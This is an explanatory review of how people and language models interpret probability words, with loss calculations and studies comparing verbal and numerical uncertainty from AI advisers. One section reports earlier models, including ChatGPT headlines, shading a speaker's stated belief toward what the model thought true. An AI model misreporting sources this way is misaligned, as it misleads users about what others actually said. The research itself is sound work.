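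Kucharski's much larger quiz shows hardly any such difference. The standard deviation was 11.3 points for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", and "improbable" varied slightly less than "probable". Misreading may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. If 3% of readers miss the "un" in "highly unlikely" and answer 90%, while everyone else answers 7%, those misreadings alone produce a standard deviation of 14 points. Kucharski removed extreme answers for this reason, but Thimons kept them.

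Disagreement over "unlikely" is probably more harmful than disagreement over "likely", even when the readings of each word span the same number of percentage points. Readings of 60% and 85% for "likely" differ by a factor of 1.4, while readings of 5% and 30% for "unlikely" differ by a factor of six. Many action thresholds, such as the road crews' 12.5%, lie between 5% and 30%.

### What the models take the words to mean

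Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 phrases conveys, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked about each phrase ten times, with no surrounding sentence, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of their other readings were higher than the human ones. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People split into two groups over this word, so a model that reads it as 51% may agree with one group and differ from the other by nearly 50 points.

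The gap was much smaller for "likely" and "unlikely". The researchers tested whether the two words are exact opposites by adding their average readings, which would total 100% if they were. The total was 95.7% for the models and 85% for humans, so the models were 10.7 points higher, or an average of about 5 points per word. There was weak evidence of a larger gap for negative phrases than for positive ones.

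The researchers acknowledge that some of this gap may come from the age of the human benchmark. The same total is 91.6% in Kucharski's quiz, which would put the models only about 2 points too high per word. In Wintle and colleagues' study, the averages from people who judged the phrases without a surrounding sentence add up to 97%, slightly more than the models' total.

If a model and a reader attach different probabilities to the same word, the effect depends on whether the event is good or bad. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and a patient takes it to mean 19%. She will be falsely reassured if the word describes side effects, and too pessimistic if it describes recovery. This assumes that models choose words in the same way as they interpret them, which a test of interpretation alone cannot show.

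Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent with themselves but less consistent with each other. It also produced some strange failures. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, once reasoned that "impossible" meant 90%. When asked about "almost certain", another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, instead estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing and answered 1%.

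### Do chatbots mean 80% when people hear 65%?

A much larger gap appeared in a Fortune headline in February 2026. The headline, on an article by the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal, begins *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* and continues that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%". It presents these numbers as a finding, but Kejriwal uses them in the article only as an illustration, writing that a model "might" use the word for 80% while a reader assumes something closer to 65%.

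The underlying study is Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, which the journal npj Complexity published in 2026. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama models from Meta, and ERNIE-4 from the Chinese company Baidu, all of which were old by the time of publication. In the 2024 version, GPT-4's readings differed significantly from people's on 12 of 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's on 11. Ballon (2026), in the University of Southern California's account *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, gives 13 of 17 for the published version.

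The 2024 version reports a 15-point difference between GPT-4's median for "likely" and the human one, so the headline has the size of the gap right for GPT-4, but its two percentages seem to be about 5 points too low. The human readings come from *Perception of Probability Words*, for which Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019) surveyed 123 of his social media contacts, mostly undergraduates. Their median for "likely" was 70%, which implies about 85% for GPT-4. Both medians for "highly likely" were 90%, so the two phrases were 20 points apart for people and about five points apart for GPT-4.

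The people and the models also answered different questions. The people gave numbers for phrases on their own, while GPT-4 read the phrases in short sentences, such as one about a museum getting crowded at weekends, and had to give its own probability for the event. Its knowledge that museums do get crowded at weekends, rather than the phrase, may have raised its answer.

When the researchers translated the sentences into Chinese, GPT-4's medians also changed, by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 points for "we doubt". The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which may account for much of the 40-point change.

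### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model's choice of words agrees with its interpretation of them. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 43 becomes "about even" and "about even" becomes 50, the error is 7 points. Each model did this 150 times, five times for each of 30 randomly drawn numbers.

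A model with few phrases can't avoid some error. Suppose it returns only *k* different numbers. At best, these are the midpoints of *k* equal bins, each 100/*k* points wide. A number drawn at random from a bin is on average a quarter of the bin's width from the midpoint, so the smallest possible average error is 25/*k*. That is 5 points with five numbers and 2.5 with ten. A model that always answers 50 has an average error of 25.

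The last column of the table divides 25 by the model's error. It gives the number of equal bins that would produce the same error if the model used them perfectly.

| Model | Different numbers given back | Floor | Average error | Equivalent equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
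| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 had the smallest error of the 19 models. It chose its own words, and its error was still slightly smaller than the average of about 4.7 points that two people would have if they used ODNI's scale perfectly. But although it gave back 15 different numbers, its error was no smaller than five or six well-placed numbers would produce.

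Four small models, Mistral-7B, Qwen-14B, Llama3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano, had errors above 25 points. With only 30 numbers drawn, always answering 50 could have produced an error a few points above or below 25, so these models were no better than that strategy but not clearly worse. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rose from 4.6 points for the full-size model to 9.0 for a mini version and 26.8 for nano.

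The excess over the floor may arise because the model's numbers are badly spaced, or because it chooses a phrase for one probability and interprets the same phrase as another. The floor also makes erratic models look better than they are, because scattered answers count as a large vocabulary. Gemma4 8B returned 20 different numbers, more than GPT-5.5, but when given the same number five times, it typically chose about three different phrases.

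This matters when one AI passes a phrase to another, for instance when a second model summarises an adviser's report for the user. A consistent model loses accuracy only at the first handover. If 43% becomes "about even" and then 50%, it stays at 50% at every later handover. With an inconsistent model, the probability can keep drifting. The model might choose "likely" for 60%, interpret "likely" as 75%, choose "very likely" for 75%, and interpret that as 88%, a rise of 28 percentage points in two handovers without new evidence.

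The test used the same model to write and interpret the words. In a chain of different models, disagreements about what a word means add to the error. Developers often give routine steps such as summarising to small, cheap models, which were the least reliable in the test. Passing on the probability as a number avoids this problem.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Earlier models had another weakness as go-betweens. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences in which a named person believes it is "likely", "possible" or "doubtful" that something is true, and asked what probability that person had in mind. When nobody could check the statement, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the typical human reading better than individual people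 did on average.

The researchers then used easy quiz statements, half of them true and half false. The speaker's word should mean the same either way, since the question is about the speaker's belief. But the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

ChatGPT's headlines showed the same tendency in June 2024. The researchers gave it two invented news items, each saying that scientists thought a claim "probable". For the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, its headline said that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, its headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. Readers may be better off with the second headline, but it doesn't report what the scientists in the story believed.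 Petridis and colleagues tested phrases on their own, so their results don't show whether newer models still do this.

### What a misreading costs

If an adviser's probability *p* is right but a reader hears *h*, the misreading adds (*h* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score, just as rounding to *h* would. Readers of the same phrase hear different numbers. If their average reading is *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, the average loss is

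(*m* − *p*)² + *s*²

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between what the adviser means and what people hear on average. The second is the variance of their readings, which remains even if the adviser uses the word exactly as the average person does.

An adviser also uses one phrase for many estimates. If the estimates are spread evenly across the phrase's range, this adds the usual rounding loss, and *p* in the formula becomes the midpoint of the range. The table applies this to an adviser that follows ODNI's scale and to readers like those in Kucharski's quiz, who have never seen the scale. (The quiz had "highly likely" and "highly unlikely", which stand in here for ODNI's "very likely" and "very unlikely".)

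| Phrase | ODNI midpoint | Mean reading | Rounding loss | Interpretation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 3% | 3.9% | 0.0001 | 0.0037 |
| very unlikely | 12.5% | 9.2% | 0.0019 | 0.0165 |
| unlikely | 32.5% | 19.0% | 0.0052 | 0.0310 |
| roughly even chance | 50% | 50.0% | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| likely | 67.5% | 72.6% | 0.0052 | 0.0132 |
| very likely | 87.5% | 85.3% | 0.0019 | 0.0124 |
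| almost certain | 97% | 94.0% | 0.0001 | 0.0043 |
| Average, estimates spread evenly | | | 0.0033 | 0.0162 |

Interpretation loss is about five times rounding loss. Together they total 0.0195 Brier points, or about $9,700 per decision when $1 million is at stake and decision thresholds are spread evenly. For comparison, sorting probabilities into two equal bins that the reader understands would cost $10,400 per decision.

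"Unlikely" causes almost half of the interpretation loss, because ODNI applies it to chances as high as 45% and people take it to mean about 19%. An adviser could avoid this mismatch by using words as most people do. Even if it removed the bias from every phrase, variance in how people interpret them would still cause a loss of about 0.0106, three times the rounding loss. With the larger spreads that Wintle and colleagues found, the variance for "unlikely" alone would be 0.043.

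GPT-4's 15-point gap on "likely" corresponds to a loss of 0.15², or 0.0225 Brier points. That is about thirteen times the average loss from seven equal bins, and this figure excludes the variance. With a gap of 5 points, which is closer to what Petridis and colleagues' results imply for newer models, the loss is 0.0025. Disagreement among people about "likely" causes about four times that loss, so making models interpret the word like the average person would solve only a small part of the problem.

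The thirteenfold comparison also compares the loss from one phrase with the average loss across a whole scale. GPT-4 had no such gap on "almost certain" or "about even", so an adviser like it would lose 0.0225 only when it said "likely" and its own number was right. GPT-5.2, for instance, was right only 85% of the time when it stated 95% confidence on quiz questions. If it had said "highly likely" instead, the average person in Kucharski's quiz would have taken that to mean 85%, and the misreading would have corrected the overconfidence.

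### How far context helps

These calculations assume the reader has only the word to go on, but real readers also use what they know about the subject. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, how people interpret a phrase depends partly on how common they think the event is. People also tend to infer a higher probability when the outcome is severe. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) attribute this to politeness, because listeners know that speakers soften bad news and so adjust upwards. If an AI adviser has not softened anything, this adjustment makes their estimate less accurate.

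Wintle and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much it helps to read the word in a sentence. The average reading of "likely" was 75% on its own and 73% in sentences from intelligence reports. The average for "unlikely" rose from 22% to 29%, closer to ODNI's midpoint. The standard deviations of 13.0 and 20.7 points come from people who had read the sentences, so the sentences did not produce agreement. However, few members of the public know much about the future of Afghanistan, and sentences on a familiar subject might help them more.

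The loss depends on the square of the gap, so if context removed half of a 15-point gap, the loss would fall by three quarters, to 0.0056. That is still more than three times the average loss from seven equal bins. To match that average, context would have to remove nearly three quarters of the gap, leaving about 4 points. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap context removes when people talk to an AI adviser about their own affairs.

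Knowing the subject can also mislead a reader. Suppose the shop owner knows that her courier is late only one time in ten, and the adviser tells her that today's delivery will "likely" be late. She might sensibly guess that the adviser's estimate is nearer 55% than 80%. But if she lowers it to 40% because the courier is usually reliable, she counts the courier's record twice, since the adviser has already accounted for it. At 40%, she decides against a $700 backup, and if the adviser's estimate was 79%, she faces an expected loss of $790.

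## Do people decide better with words or with numbers?

All the loss calculations so far assume that a user who hears "72%" understands it as 72% and acts on it. If people misread or ignore percentages, they might decide better with words, even if they interpret the words loosely.

### The case for words

People routinely express uncertainty in words, and they use chatbots by talking to them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that AI systems need to imitate how humans express uncertainty, at least to some degree, for people to find them intuitive and trustworthy. Someone who is bad at percentages still understands "probably not". A phrase can also indicate what to do, as "some possibility" did for people advising a migraine patient in Teigen and Brun's experiment.

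Percentages can also make an adviser seem to know more than it does. Friedman and colleagues found in their tournament study that rounding loses accuracy, but they note that some scholars and practitioners think explicit probabilities make subjective judgments look more rigorous than they are and encourage analysts to be overconfident. If an AI adviser could easily answer 66% or 78% the next time it is asked, that is a good reason for it not to say "72%".

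Asking a language model for a number may make its estimate worse. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), models were generally less well calibrated when they stated a probability such as 0.95 directly than when they chose from a set of bins. This supports using coarse categories more than it supports using words, since a model can choose a bin and still report it as a number.

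The strongest argument for words is that "likely" gives the user a rough but honest estimate that she can easily understand and act on. Most parts of this argument can be tested.

### Speakers like words and listeners like numbers

Erev and Cohen (1990) described a "preference paradox" in which people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. In their study, basketball experts judged the chances of events in games, and students used those judgments to assess bets. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) cites five studies, including this one, in which listeners typically preferred numbers.

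Forecasters have a selfish reason to prefer words to numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, cite research suggesting that vague phrases help them stay credible after a mistake. A company that sells an AI adviser has the same incentive, because when a delivery is late, customers lose less trust in a chatbot that said "possibly on time" than in one that said "95% likely to be on time".

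Patients also tend to prefer numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis et al., 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands probability phrases about health. In 10 of the 12 samples asked about their preference, most people preferred numbers, alone or alongside words.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who used AI chatbots and found the same preference. Most preferred a confidence percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. Some thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a percentage for a question about a drug. One 17-year-old said he would want the percentage to be 100% if the question concerned his health.

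So words may come naturally to speakers, but that is a weak argument for using them in an AI adviser, because the user is the listener. Listeners who prefer numbers don't necessarily understand them, though.

### Are words easier for people who struggle with numbers?

Many doctors avoid percentages because they worry that some patients won't understand them. Peters, Hart and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Numbers Matter to Informed Patient Choices*. They told 905 American adults about an imaginary cholesterol drug and described the likelihood of its side effects either with or without numbers. The table shows how many people overestimated the risks.

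| Group | Without numbers | With numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Less numerate people | 69% | 18% |
| More numerate people | 66% | 6% |

When given numbers, less numerate people made three times as many of these errors as the others. But they still did far better than they had without numbers, so words were not the safer choice for them.

People greatly overestimate the risks that drug leaflets describe in words. In European leaflets, "common" officially means that a side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of patients. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, people took it to mean 34% to 71% on average.

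The test slightly favors numbers, because someone who has just read a number can repeat it without understanding it. But people who saw numbers were also more willing to take the drug, presumably because they thought side effects were less likely. This effect was weaker among less numerate people who were middle-aged or older, so some of them may have understood the number without using it.

Gurmankin, Baron and Armstrong (2004) studied how much people trusted a hypothetical doctor's statements about risk. Overall, people trusted the statements more when they included numbers, but the least numerate trusted words more. A doctor might therefore have to choose between the format such a patient trusts more and the one she understands better.

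Percentages can confuse people in other ways, especially when an AI attaches them to an answer. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

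Like the Joint Chiefs' 30%, "85% confident" doesn't specify what the percentage refers to, whereas "an 85% chance that your delivery will be late" does. Changing "85% confident" to "highly confident" would keep that ambiguity and also make the size of the probability unclear.

### What is a "likely" prize worth?

Understanding a probability is only part of making a good decision. Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether people value the same gamble differently when its odds are given in words rather than numbers.

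Two hundred people in the UK took part. In each of five rounds, a participant chose one of ten lottery tickets and learned how likely it was to win 200 pence. Of the participants, 51 were given a percentage and 149 were given a phrase from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The participant then named the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket. A computer generated a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than her price. Under these rules, it is best for a participant to name exactly what the ticket is worth to her. One round, chosen at random, counted for real money.

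| Phrase | Percentage | Expected value | Average price, percentage | Average price, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| unlikely | 25% | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| about as likely as not | 50% | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| likely | 75% | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| virtually certain | 99% | 198p | 173p | 163p |

People who saw phrases generally set lower prices than people who saw percentages, even when they took the phrases to mean about the same probabilities. To test this, the researchers asked them afterwards what probability they thought each phrase meant. They then compared those whose answers were close to the intended numbers with people who had seen percentages, matching the groups on age and gender. People who translated "likely" as 75–80% priced the ticket about 23 pence lower than those who were told 75%. For "about as likely as not", the gap was 14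 pence.

The researchers attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% can't be sure she has read it correctly, so she may treat the ticket like a bet on the second urn.

If this is right, words lose decision value beyond interpretation loss, because they change what people do even when people attach the right number to them. But the evidence is thin. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the five phrases, with p-values of about 0.05 and 0.03, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for five tests. Of the 149 people who saw "likely", only 61 translated it closely enough, and were similar enough in other ways, to stay in the comparison.

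Lower prices were also not always worse. Because the offers were spread evenly, the expected loss from naming the wrong price is calculated in the same way as regret with evenly spread thresholds. For someone who cares only about the average payout, it is the square of the pricing error divided by 400 pence. Going by the average prices in the table, people lost about 4.3 pence per ticket with percentages and 4.2 pence with phrases.

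The two are so close because people in both groups asked far too much for tickets that would probably lose. Phrases lowered the prices of the 25% and 50% tickets, bringing them closer to expected value, but also lowered the price of the 99% ticket, which was already too low. This calculation leaves out differences between individuals, and prices for the tickets that were more likely to win varied more with phrases. Bodenberger and Thommes conclude that words made decisions less rational only when the chance of winning was high, and their data don't support a broader claim.

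Numeracy affected people's prices for the 1% ticket more than format did. The two most numerate quarters of participants priced it 39 to 62 pence lower than the least numerate quarter, which brought them much closer to its value of 2 pence. The researchers do not report whether phrases helped less numerate people more than others.

Format can also change which gamble people prefer. In *Do Decision Quality and Preference Order Depend on Whether Probabilities Are Verbal or Numerical?* (1994), González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten found that the size of the prize had more influence on how people ranked gambles when probabilities were given in words, and the chance of winning had more influence when they were given in numbers. This may be because it is hard to give much weight to a difference between "likely" and "probable". A shop owner comparing two couriers might therefore pay too much attention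 to their prices, which she knows exactly, and too little to how often they are late.

### When numbers make people more cautious

Words seem to have made lottery players more cautious, but they had the opposite effect on national security professionals. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with these professionals because critics of numerical probabilities had often warned that precision would bias decision makers. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information than those who received words.

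One possible explanation is that lottery players have no reason to favour a particular ticket, whereas an official may already favour an operation. She can take "a fair chance" as encouragement, as Kennedy apparently did, but would find it harder to read 30% that way.

This result weakens the fear that numbers make people reckless, but it doesn't show that numbers led to better decisions. Rejecting a risky operation is a mistake if its odds are good enough. Wanting more information makes sense only if the information could change the decision and is worth the delay.

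The critics were right, however, that giving numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were worst at estimating. The researchers think training may correct this. The problem affects people who make estimates, not those who receive them, so it is no reason to withhold an AI adviser's number from its user. But it does matter for an analyst who reads an AI's forecast and then has to write down her own probability.

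### Forecasts that sound like advice

Collins and Mandel tested the claim that probabilities expressed in words convey recommendations. In their second experiment, 601 Canadians and Americans read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance" of doing so. Participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation to buy or not to buy.

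Forecasts in words conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while forecasts in numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. The difference was moderate for low forecasts, about half a standard deviation, and very small for high ones. "Likely" and "75%" both sound encouraging. "Unlikely" sounds like a warning, but "a 25% chance" can still draw attention to a possible gain.

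So words do signal what to do, mainly when the probability is low. But the adviser in the story hadn't recommended anything, and the right choice depended on how much the investor could gain or lose. If a stock has a 25% chance of earning her $1,000 and will otherwise lose her $200, buying it is worth $100 on average, but "unlikely to rise" would discourage her from buying it. The phrase suggests the same action to every listener, even if they have different thresholds for acting.

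The experiment also measured how credible people found the adviser once they knew the outcome. Earlier work by Jenkins, Harris and Lark had suggested that forecasters keep more credibility when they use numbers, but they had only tested cases in which the less probable outcome occurred. Collins and Mandel found the same effect when the stock rose after a low forecast, with people finding the adviser less credible if he had called a rise "unlikely" than if he had given it a 25% chance. But when the stock fell, they found him more credible if he had said "unlikely". Format made no difference for the high forecasts. These results matched those of their first experiment, with 258 people.

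A well-calibrated adviser's 25% forecasts come true only a quarter of the time, so saying "unlikely" instead would help his credibility more often than hurt it. If we weight the two effects by how often each outcome should occur, words have an average advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.45 in the first, where the low forecast was 20%. Using numbers therefore doesn't reliably make an adviser seem more credible.

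However, credibility had little to do with good forecasting. Advisers with smaller forecast errors seemed more credible, but this link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for a combined measure of how clear the implied recommendation was and whether it had worked. That measure was much more strongly correlated with credibility when advisers used words (0.70) than when they used numbers (0.25). People who hear words seem to judge an adviser largely by whether his apparent advice worked, which is a poor way to judge his probabilities.

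Participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, far higher than in other studies, which is a reason for caution about the details. Perhaps some participants gave the chance that the stock would *not* rise. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts use numbers for forecasts and give any advice separately, with reasons.

### When two advisers agree

People tend to average numerical forecasts from different advisers, but they treat each "likely" as another reason to expect the event. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight experiments on this with 7,334 participants. When two advisers both gave 60%, people tended to stay at about 60%, but when both said "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that the event was "very likely". The effect also occurred with probabilities below 50%, and it influenced what people chose to buy.

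When two advisers give the same probability, it can be right either to become more confident than both or to stay at their estimate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any advice, and two advisers with entirely separate evidence each put it at 72%. Together their evidence implies about 87%, so someone who moves to "very likely" is about right, and someone who stays at 72% is too cautious. If both advisers rely on the same evidence, the second adds nothing, and 72% is correct.

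Two chatbots that have read the same courier's tracking page are closer to the second case. Suppose both estimate a 72% chance of a late delivery. A backup order now costs the shop owner $800, so her threshold for buying one is 80%. If she hears "72%" twice, she will probably stay at 72% and not buy. If she hears "likely" twice and concludes that a delay is "very likely", she may think the chance is about 85% and buy. She would then spend $800 to avoid an expected loss of $720.

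In Kucharski's quiz, the average reader took "likely" to mean 72.6% and "highly likely" to mean 85.3%. Suppose a second opinion moves this reader from "likely" to "highly likely" without adding evidence. If the first reading was right, the move adds 0.016 to the expected Brier score, about nine times the average loss from rounding to seven equal bins. This risk grows as it becomes easier to ask several AI systems the same question.

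### Does it help when an AI admits doubt?

Experiments with AI advisers have mostly compared some expression of uncertainty with none. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no better.

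The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how confident the models were. People estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So words can correct misplaced trust when they reflect the model's real confidence. However, the researchers compared the new wording with explanations that gave no useful sign of doubt, not with percentages.

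In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and gave more correct answers. They were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, though they sometimes still did. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

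Hedging does not always help in this way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. If an AI hedges about everything, its users can't tell which answers to doubt.

The effect of a phrase also depends on things unrelated to probability. According to *Rel-A.I* (2024), people rely much less on a moderately confident statement if the AI usually sounds certain than if it usually sounds unsure. They also rely more on "I believe the answer is B" when the AI first says that it is happy to help, although the greeting gives no information about whether B is correct. If politeness can change how uncertain an answer sounds, it is hard to call words a natural way to convey uncertainty.

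### Words against percentages from the same AI

Warren and colleagues ran the largest experiment to randomly assign people to words or percentages from the same AI, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw the chatbot's confidence labeled as high or low, and others saw it as a figure of 85% or 30%. Others saw a worded hint alongside the chatbot's sources, the sources alone, or no indicator.

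People trusted the chatbot most when it used the labels and least when it used percentages. The gap was small (0.13 standard deviations) and disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct, which affected their trust far more than any indicator did.

When many of the answers are wrong, an indicator needs to help people judge each answer, not just increase their trust. Neither format did this well. Across all the formats that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The researchers found no sign that this gap depended on the format. An answer with 30% confidence is more likely to be wrong than right, yet people who saw low confidence still rated the answers well above the middle of the scale.

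The experiment was also a weak test of precision. It used only two levels of confidence, so "high" and "low" distinguished the answers as well as 85% and 30% did. The participants saw a single answer and had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show which format leads to better choices.

In *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) gave 441 people advice from a classification algorithm. Numbers showing the algorithm's certainty helped people notice uncertainty and errors, but people relied on its advice far less than the numbers justified. Verbal explanations made people rely on it more, but also made them more likely to trust it too much. The verbal explanations were like those a language model might write, rather than phrases such as "likely", so the arguments in them may have caused the extra trust.

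Coarse signals can also be colors. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and marked each with either a decimal, such as 0.57, or a traffic light. The group shown decimals chose correctly 92% of the time, and the group shown traffic lights did so 91% of the time.

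Two of the emails on which the groups differed show how rounding can affect a choice. In both, the AI ranked the correct reply second. In the first, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had a yellow light. In the traffic-light group, 88% chose correctly, compared with only 66% in the decimal group. The yellow lights made the replies look equally good, so people may have read both more carefully, while the decimals gave the wrong reply a higher score. In the second email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, and their lights were yellow and red. The decimal group did better on this one, by 96% to 84%, perhaps because the red light discouraged people from even considering the correct reply.

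With only two such emails, the difference could come from the emails themselves. The group with traffic lights rated the task slightly more demanding, at 32 out of 100 against 27, but the gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that coarse signals are less work.

Adding words to a number may not do much either. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI that always displayed its certainty as a number. Some also read an explanation of its verdict, and others read why it was uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to report results from the same experiment. People's confidence in their decisions averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in every group, and their reported reliance on the AI barely differed. But they were more confident when the number showed high certainty.

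Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested "granularity", meaning how much text a confidence mark covers, not how precise the number is. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, a score for each word, or no score.

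A score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers and did not make them agree with the AI more often. Scores for individual words made them agree with it more, and scores for each step led them to do less of their own checking. None of these reliably made their answers more accurate. The experiment presented uncertainty only as numbers, so it doesn't compare numbers with words, but it does show that displaying numbers is not enough to improve decisions.

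### Why better information may not help

These results were disappointing because most of the experiments asked people to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, and many had little other information. Suppose someone has to choose between four possible answers to a medical question and knows nothing about the subject. Her own guess has a 25% chance of being right, so she should accept the AI's answer whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be correct. Knowing which probability is correct can't improve her decision, because both are above 25%.

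*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports a similar result from an experiment. People accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it was confident, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Confidence scores are more useful when people can do the task themselves. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only 2%. People followed confident recommendations even when these were wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that users have difficulty detecting miscalibration. An AI that gives miscalibrated percentages might do less harm if it used words instead, but only because people would learn less from it.

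The shop owner compares the adviser's probability with the cost of a backup order rather than checking the adviser's work, so a few percentage points can matter even if she knows nothing about couriers. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives people an AI's probability as either "likely" or "72%", varies the probability and the cost of acting, and pays them according to the result.

### Which benefits of words are real?

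Words convey a recommendation more clearly than numbers when the probability is low. This helps someone who wants to know what to do, provided the adviser knows what that person stands to gain and lose. People also judge an AI's answers better when it expresses doubt in words than when it expresses none, as long as it expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. For someone who only wants to know whether an answer needs checking, "low confidence" may be as useful as "30%".

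None of these experiments shows that people understand a probability better in words. That claim is least convincing for less numerate people, whom words are supposed to help most. They may trust words more, but in the study of side effects they were almost four times as likely to overestimate the risk without numbers as with them. That study concerned a drug rather than an AI adviser. Less numerate people did have difficulty with percentages, which is a reason to keep the number and explain it better.

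## Can words be made to carry the number?

An AI adviser could keep using phrases and lose much less if its readers knew what the phrases meant. It could publish a verbal scale, as ODNI does. An adviser that follows ODNI's scale loses an average of 0.0033 Brier points to rounding if its reader knows the scale, and 0.0195 in total if the reader has to guess. But a published scale only helps readers who look at it, and about half of readers don't.

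### A scale that half the readers never open

The experiment on intelligence reports in *Verbal probabilities* also compared four ways of presenting ODNI's ranges. Each person read eight sentences and gave a lowest, highest and most likely probability for each. One group saw only the phrases. A second could click a link to the full scale, and a third could hover over a phrase to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

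Only 47% of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. Of the people with the mouse-over box, 46% used it, even though the researchers had added an instruction about it after only 4 of 12 people noticed the box in a pilot. The paper also describes a study of climate reports by Budescu and colleagues, in which people opened the scale one time in eight. They probably saw no reason to look up a word as ordinary as "likely".

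The researchers measured agreement as the overlap between a person's range and the official one, divided by the whole span the two cover. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points of a 19-point span, so agreement is 53%. Average agreement was 32% for phrases alone and 39% with the link. It was still only 44% among people who clicked at least once, and they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

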